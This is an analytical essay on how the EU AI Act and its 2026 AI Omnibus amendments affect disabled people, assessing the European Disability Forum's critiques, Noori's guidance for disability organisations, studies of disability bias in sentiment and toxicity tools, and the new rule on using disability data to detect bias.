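Noori illustrates bias with a study of sentiment analysis, software that rates how positive or negative a text is. In *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities*, Narayanan Venkit and Wilson (2021) ran simple sentences through TextBlob, which scores text from -1 to +1. "My neighbour is a tall person" scored 0.00. Replacing "tall" with "blind" gave a score of -0.50, and replacing it with "mentally handicapped" gave -0.10. Noori imagines a hate speech filter that removes everything below -0.30.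 It would delete the harmless sentence about a blind neighbour and keep the one with the more offensive term.

The cut-off is Noori's own, and these scores come from one tool and one sentence. The study's tests of software built to detect toxic comments are better evidence for his point. The researchers took real tweets and swapped the words for disability. One classifier gave an average toxicity of 0.30 to tweets with words such as "deaf", "blind" and "mentally handicapped", and 0.09 to the same tweets with words such as "tall". With clinical terms such as "visual impairment", the average was 0.13. Part of the gap may therefore come from "handicapped", which there is some reason to flag.

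Narayanan Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, again found significant bias in all four sentiment tools and both toxicity tools they tested. These tools are much simpler than today's large language models, so a current chatbot or filter may not give similar scores.

Annex III does not list content moderation, so Article 10 would not apply to Noori's example of a hate speech filter. It would apply to hiring software that rated written answers in the same way and marked down every applicant who mentioned being blind. A provider could find that fault with little effort by copying the researchers, who wrote 1,126 test sentences and compared the scores when only a word or two changed. This method can only find bias against words included in the test sentences.

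### Are some uses wrong even when the AI is accurate?

Noori warns that removing bias is not enough, because some uses of AI are wrong even when the system is accurate. He gives no example there, but his guide reports that police in the UK passed footage of disabled protesters to the authorities that decide on their benefits. More accurate face recognition would make this practice more frightening.

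Some software can detect a disability from the way someone walks or types. EDF warned in 2021 that biometric systems could reveal a person's disability without her knowledge, and more accurate systems reveal more. Article 5(1)(g) forbids using biometric systems to infer traits such as sexual orientation and union membership, but it doesn't include disability. Many disabled people have the same reasons to keep their disability private as others have for keeping those traits private. Lawmakers should add disability to the list, with an exception for medical diagnosis.

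The argument gives much weaker support to the rest of EDF's demands. If AI could correctly work out how many hours of help someone needs, and that person could challenge the result, it is hard to see what would be wrong with using it. A ban would leave the decision to officials and recruiters, who can also be biased and are harder to test, since nobody can test a recruiter on 1,126 sentences. By making an exception for emergency calls, EDF itself accepts that AI can be worth its risks.

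EDF's best reply is that people can't challenge discrimination they don't know about. But a ban has the same problem, because an employer can hide a forbidden tool as easily as a biased one. The high-risk rules at least require the provider to test the system before selling it. Regulation is therefore the better choice for hiring, education and benefits, provided the rules apply. They don't yet, because the AI Omnibus postponed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III, as the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

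### Do fixed categories miss real harm?

Noori also objects to the risk categories themselves. Politicians decided in advance which uses are dangerous. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a legal chapter on Article 5, calls this approach "top-down". EDF's allies in digital rights wanted a law based on rights instead. Noori argues that the categories miss cumulative harm, where many small disadvantages add up, and intersectional discrimination, where disability combines with something like race or gender.

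A hypothetical job search illustrates cumulative harm. Suppose it involves five automated steps, from the targeted advertisement to the final ranking, and each lets disabled people through at 90% of the rate for everyone else. Each step might look acceptable by itself, but together they let disabled people through at about 59% of the rate for everyone else (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

The Act does not address this harm because it assesses one system at a time. The gap is not in the categories, since Annex III covers recruitment from the advertisement to the selection. A law based on rights would not necessarily do better, because a court hearing a claim about one rejection would usually look at one employer and one tool.

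Intersectional discrimination is a stronger objection. A provider's tool may treat women fairly on average, and disabled people fairly on average, while rejecting disabled women. Article 10 does not expressly require the provider to check combinations. Even a willing provider soon runs out of data, because a test with 1,000 applicants might include 50 disabled women, with only five of them from a particular ethnic minority. The Act takes some account of combinations elsewhere. The European Commission reads the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities as covering several at once, such as disability and extreme poverty, and thinks the combination may make the harm worse.

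Fixed categories also have an advantage for disabled people. A rejected applicant doesn't have to prove that hiring software is risky, because Annex III already classifies it as high-risk. The categories can also change. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI Omnibus, added bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, but none of the bans EDF had asked for. The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

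Noori contributed to the coalition's joint assessment of April 2024, which Amnesty International published, as did Mher Hakobyan, who had moved from EDF to Amnesty. The assessment objects that, after heavy lobbying by industry, lawmakers let providers decide that a system in a listed area is not high-risk. This loophole is real but smaller than the assessment suggests, because Article 6(3) never lets providers exempt systems that profile people, and software that ranks applicants or scores benefit claimants will usually do that.

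The coalition calls the partial victories on bans an "important signal" but fears that the exceptions make the remaining uses look legitimate. It also wrongly describes biometric categorisation as prohibited at work and in education, when the Act's ban depends on which trait is inferred, not where the system is used. Noori's guide is more careful about legitimacy, explaining that the Act does not itself authorise the police to use face recognition, because they still need permission under another law.

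The coalition's harshest judgement is that none of the bans "meaningfully apply" to migration. This goes slightly too far, because the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has no exception for border authorities. But the coalition is right to complain about secrecy, because police and migration authorities register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. A disability organisation may therefore never find out which systems they use.

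## How can disability organisations use the Act, and what did the 2026 amendments change?

Noori wants national disability organisations to help enforce the Act. In his guides, he advises them to find out which AI systems are in use, help the people affected ask for explanations, and take the evidence to regulators. Much of this has to wait because it depends on duties for high-risk systems that the AI Omnibus postponed.

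### The guides and their advice

Noori wrote the first guide, in October 2024, for EDF's members and other disability organisations in the EU. He tells them to watch for government plans to use AI in areas such as benefits, policing, exams and dementia care, and to get to know the regulators early. He also wants them to work with digital rights groups, trade unions and patient organisations, which can help collect testimonies about systems that don't work.

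This takes money. Noori suggests applying to funders such as the European AI & Society Fund and asking governments for support, as Quinn recommended in his UN report. Noori also says disability organisations should make sure they are paid if regulators want their advice on real-world tests of AI.

Noori (2025), in *A guide to monitor implementation in your country*, updates the advice and corrects the 2024 guide's error of treating general-purpose AI as the Act's "limited risk" tier. Readers of the earlier guide could have concluded that a chatbot built on a general-purpose model was never high-risk. Noori now explains that such a chatbot becomes part of a high-risk system if, for example, a company uses it to interview job applicants.

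The European Disability Forum's *The AI Act in 2026* is the programme for a two-hour webinar introducing the 2026 edition of the guide. Noori has 15 minutes to cover the guide and the AI Omnibus. Other speakers are to cover equality bodies and the Data Omnibus, a separate proposal to change the EU's privacy laws.

### What the Act offers someone who is refused support

Suppose a city uses software to assess how many hours of personal assistance disabled residents need, and one woman gets too few. The Act has five tools that could help her or an organisation acting for people like her.

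Article 27 should help before the city switches the software on, because it requires the city to assess how the system could affect fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, how humans will oversee it and what happens if things go wrong. The city must then notify the regulator of the results. The article applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses a hiring tool doesn't have to do an assessment.

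Both of Noori's guides wrongly say that "developers" must do this assessment, so an organisation that relied on them might write to the software company instead of the city. Elsewhere, the guides correctly name public authorities, banks and insurers. They also say that developers must consult disability organisations, but recital 96 says only that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups. An organisation that wants to be consulted should therefore ask, and remind the city that the CRPD requires public authorities to consult disabled people.

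Her organisation could learn from the public database under Article 71 that the city uses the software, because public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems. Private deployers don't have to, so for hiring tools the database can show that a product is on sale in a country but not which employers have bought it. Noori's advice to work with trade unions is useful here because staff may know what their employer uses.

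Article 86 lets the woman ask the city to explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Noori's guides mention research on banks that judged creditworthiness partly by how applicants capitalised words, which put people with dyslexia at a disadvantage. A good explanation could reveal a criterion like that, but it couldn't show whether the system treats disabled people worse in general, so organisations need to collect many cases.

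Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces it. An organisation can complain in its own name, so the person affected doesn't have to come forward. The authority can inspect data sets and even source code, and fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the authority decides whether to investigate, and Article 85 doesn't entitle the person affected to a ruling or compensation.

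If the authority does nothing, she can try an equality body. Article 77 lets these bodies obtain documents that companies must keep under the Act, which neither she nor her organisation could demand. If the documents aren't enough to show whether the system discriminates, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. The Act gives the equality body no power to make the city change anything, though national equality law may.

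### How long will she have to wait?

The AI Omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's high-risk chapter. These sections will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Section 3 contains the impact assessment and the accessibility duty in Article 16(l), so both are postponed.

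The other four tools are outside those sections and have formally applied since August 2026, but their use is limited because the rules that define a high-risk system are in Section 1. Article 111(2), a transitional rule, also exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new dates from everything in the Act except the bans, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

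So if the city buys its software in 2027 and the design stays the same, the woman may have no right to an explanation under the Act until August 2030. A job applicant could wait even longer, because an unchanged hiring tool might never have to comply. The European Union clarified in the amending regulation that companies can keep selling new copies of such a system. The original Act already had a transitional rule, but the delay extends it to another 16 months of new Annex III systems. Many systems will lose the exemption because AI companies update their products often, but there will surely be disputes about which changes are "significant".

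None of EDF's six points about the AI Omnibus mentions this rule, though it could matter more to some people than the delay itself.

Organisations can already complain about banned practices and use other laws, such as data protection law, which gives people a right to information about some fully automated decisions. In France, 14 organisations, including the disability organisation APF France handicap, went to court over an algorithm that the national family benefits fund uses to pick people for investigation. According to an analysis by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, cited in Noori's 2025 guide, a disability could be enough to push someone over the threshold for investigation. Noori has also spoken to European Parliament committees, apparently in late 2024, about AI checks on people who seek support.

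### Why lawmakers chose a delay

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and delayed most of the high-risk duties, which would have started to apply six days later. The technical standards and guidance on how to comply were late, as were many of the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. Lawmakers gave these as the main reasons for the delay, and feared that companies would otherwise face much higher costs.

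The lack of standards is a serious argument for delaying the duty to check data for bias. Article 10 doesn't say how many disabled people a test should include or how large a difference in results is acceptable, so a small company without a standard would have to guess. But it is a poor argument for delaying accessibility, because EN 301 549, the standard Noori recommends to providers, predates the Act. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for Article 16(l) and the definition of a high-risk system, and postponed the rest.

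The delay gives EDF more time to influence the standards, which is part of its AI project. Regulators presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the Act, so the people who write the standard largely decide how much testing for disability bias is enough. The Canadian standard that Noori helped write could serve as a model, but it is voluntary, and following it creates no such presumption in the EU.

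The AI Omnibus also requires the Commission to request new standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws at the same time. The standards are supposed to cover obligations in Section 3 as well as Section 2. EDF should ask for them to cover accessibility, since the AI Act's existing presumption of conformity doesn't extend to Article 16(l).

### EDF's other objections

The European Disability Forum set out its objections in two documents in June 2026, after Parliament had approved the deal but before the Council had. Noori prepared the longer one, *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*. The other is a summary, *6 ways the AI Omnibus weakens protections for persons with disabilities*.

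The title of the summary is misleading, because one of the six changes strengthens protection. EDF welcomes the new ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It objects only that lawmakers added a major ban to a law they had presented as simplification, without enough time for consultation and careful drafting. That complaint about procedure is fair, but the ban doesn't reduce disabled people's protection and may well increase it. Noori's 2025 guide reports that people use deepfakes to exploit people with Down syndrome. The ban could apply where such an image is sexual and shows an identifiable person, but it wouldn't apply where the person is invented.

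The delay is another of the six, and EDF gives the new dates correctly. But its briefing uses AI in vehicles as an example of a system that the duties will cover from August 2028. The Act leaves vehicles to separate legislation, so most of its high-risk duties will not apply to them directly even then.

Under the original Article 77, an equality body could ask a company directly for documents about a high-risk system. It must now ask the market surveillance authority, which has to get them from the company if necessary and hand them over "without undue delay". EDF fears that requests will be delayed by overstretched regulators who know product safety better than discrimination. Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, share its concerns.

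They are right to worry, especially as the law sets no deadline. But EDF overlooks an improvement. The new article is no longer limited to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, so an equality body could also ask for information about other AI. Equality bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to question companies directly, so those with strong powers under national law may lose very little.

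**AI literacy.** EDF says that organisations used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to support AI literacy. The old duty was weaker than this suggests, because organisations only had to ensure sufficient literacy "to their best extent", as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows. They must still take measures to support it, but under the amended text, they explicitly don't have to guarantee any particular level.

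EDF's example is an official who trusts an AI recommendation on disability benefits because she knows too little about disability support to question it. Article 26 addresses this more directly by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to choose human overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The AI Omnibus delays that requirement but doesn't weaken it.

Authority may matter more than training. Noori's 2025 guide describes an Amnesty International report on Serbia, where many social workers deferred to an automated welfare registry even when they knew its data were wrong. A course on AI would not have told them anything new. (Serbia is not in the EU, so the Act doesn't apply to its welfare system.)

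**Registration.** If a provider decides that a system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, it must still enter the system in the public database. EDF counts this as a safeguard that survived but got weaker, because companies can now register less detail. They no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available. A Portuguese disability organisation could therefore find an exempted hiring tool in the database but not be able to tell whether it is sold in Portugal. That undermines Noori's advice to use the database to monitor AI in one's own country. Lawmakers wanted to reduce paperwork, but listing the countries would have taken a company a few minutes.

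EDF also missed a change that affects accessibility. The AI Omnibus moves machinery to the part of the Act that leaves most rules to product legislation. The Commission must copy several of the AI Act's requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028, but accessibility is not one of them. The accessibility requirement in Article 16(l) will no longer apply to AI that a factory robot relies on to avoid hitting people, as it would have under the original Act. This probably affects few people, but it could determine whether a disabled employee who works next to such a robot can do the job.

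### Should companies use disability data to find bias?

The hardest of the six changes concerns sensitive data. EU data protection law restricts the use of information about health, which usually includes disability. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this exception to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI. None of them needs consent from the people whose data they use.

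The organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) or anonymised data, are inadequate for detecting and correcting bias. It must protect the sensitive data, restrict who can see them, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

Lawmakers argue that finding bias is in the public interest, and that bias can also come from deployers or from AI outside the high-risk tier. They give the example of software that assesses applications for public permits or licences and may exclude certain groups.

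An invented example shows why a tester may need to know who is disabled. A hiring tool assesses 2,000 applicants, 100 of whom are disabled. It accepts 570 of the 1,900 non-disabled applicants (30%) but only 15 of the disabled applicants (15%). Without information about disability, the tester sees only that the tool accepted 585 people, about 29%, and can't see the difference between the two groups.

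EDF agrees that organisations must find and correct bias, but it calls the new rule "highly problematic". It says industry pushed for the change, and that employers and public bodies will largely judge for themselves whether they need the data and have kept to the limits. It also fears "unpaid data extraction". For instance, developers of sign-language AI want recordings of people's faces and bodies, and developers of speech recognition want recordings of unusual voices. EDF thinks disabled people should have a choice about providing such data, keep some control over it and receive fair compensation.

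Article 4a is narrower than that fear suggests, because it doesn't oblige anyone to hand over data or allow a company to collect voices just to make a better product. But a speech recogniser that works poorly for people with unusual speech may well be discriminatory, and retraining it on their voices is one way to "correct" the bias. A company could use that argument to get voice data for free that it would otherwise have had to pay for. EDF is right that the line between correcting bias and developing a product isn't clear.

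The alternatives to using real data without consent have problems too. Swapping words in invented sentences requires no personal data, but it doesn't work for video interview tools, which react to how real people move and speak. EDF warns that synthetic data may reproduce gaps in the original data. For example, if no wheelchair user in the original data moves backwards, the synthetic ones probably won't either.

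Asking for consent would respect people's choice, and paying volunteers would meet EDF's demand for fair terms. This is the best approach for testing sign-language or speech products. It works less well for hiring, because applicants may feel they can't refuse an employer. People with the most stigmatised conditions are also the least likely to volunteer, so the test could miss those who most need it.

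So some use of disability data without consent seems justified, at least for providers of high-risk systems, who will have a duty to look for bias. The case for letting deployers use it is much weaker. A software company that learns which people in its test data have epilepsy usually makes no decisions about them, but their employer does. The conditions forbid the employer from reusing the information, but a manager can't forget what she has read, and an employee who misses a promotion would struggle to prove that the information played a part.

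Article 4a also lets deployers, and organisations working with AI that isn't high-risk, use disability data to look for bias, but it expressly doesn't oblige them to look. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty, but not until December 2027 at the earliest, although they have been allowed to use the data since July 2026. Lawmakers reasonably wanted to give them time to prepare, but for now organisations may use people's disability data and none of them has to use it to make AI fairer.

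More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data from Article 4a, but the final text does not exclude it.

A better rule would have let an independent organisation, such as an equality body, hold the disability data and test the employer's system. The employer would learn whether the system was biased without learning who was disabled. Article 4a seems to rule this out, because it bars other parties from accessing the sensitive data. The same condition could obstruct the independent audits that Noori's guides recommend for AI used in benefits, loans and insurance.
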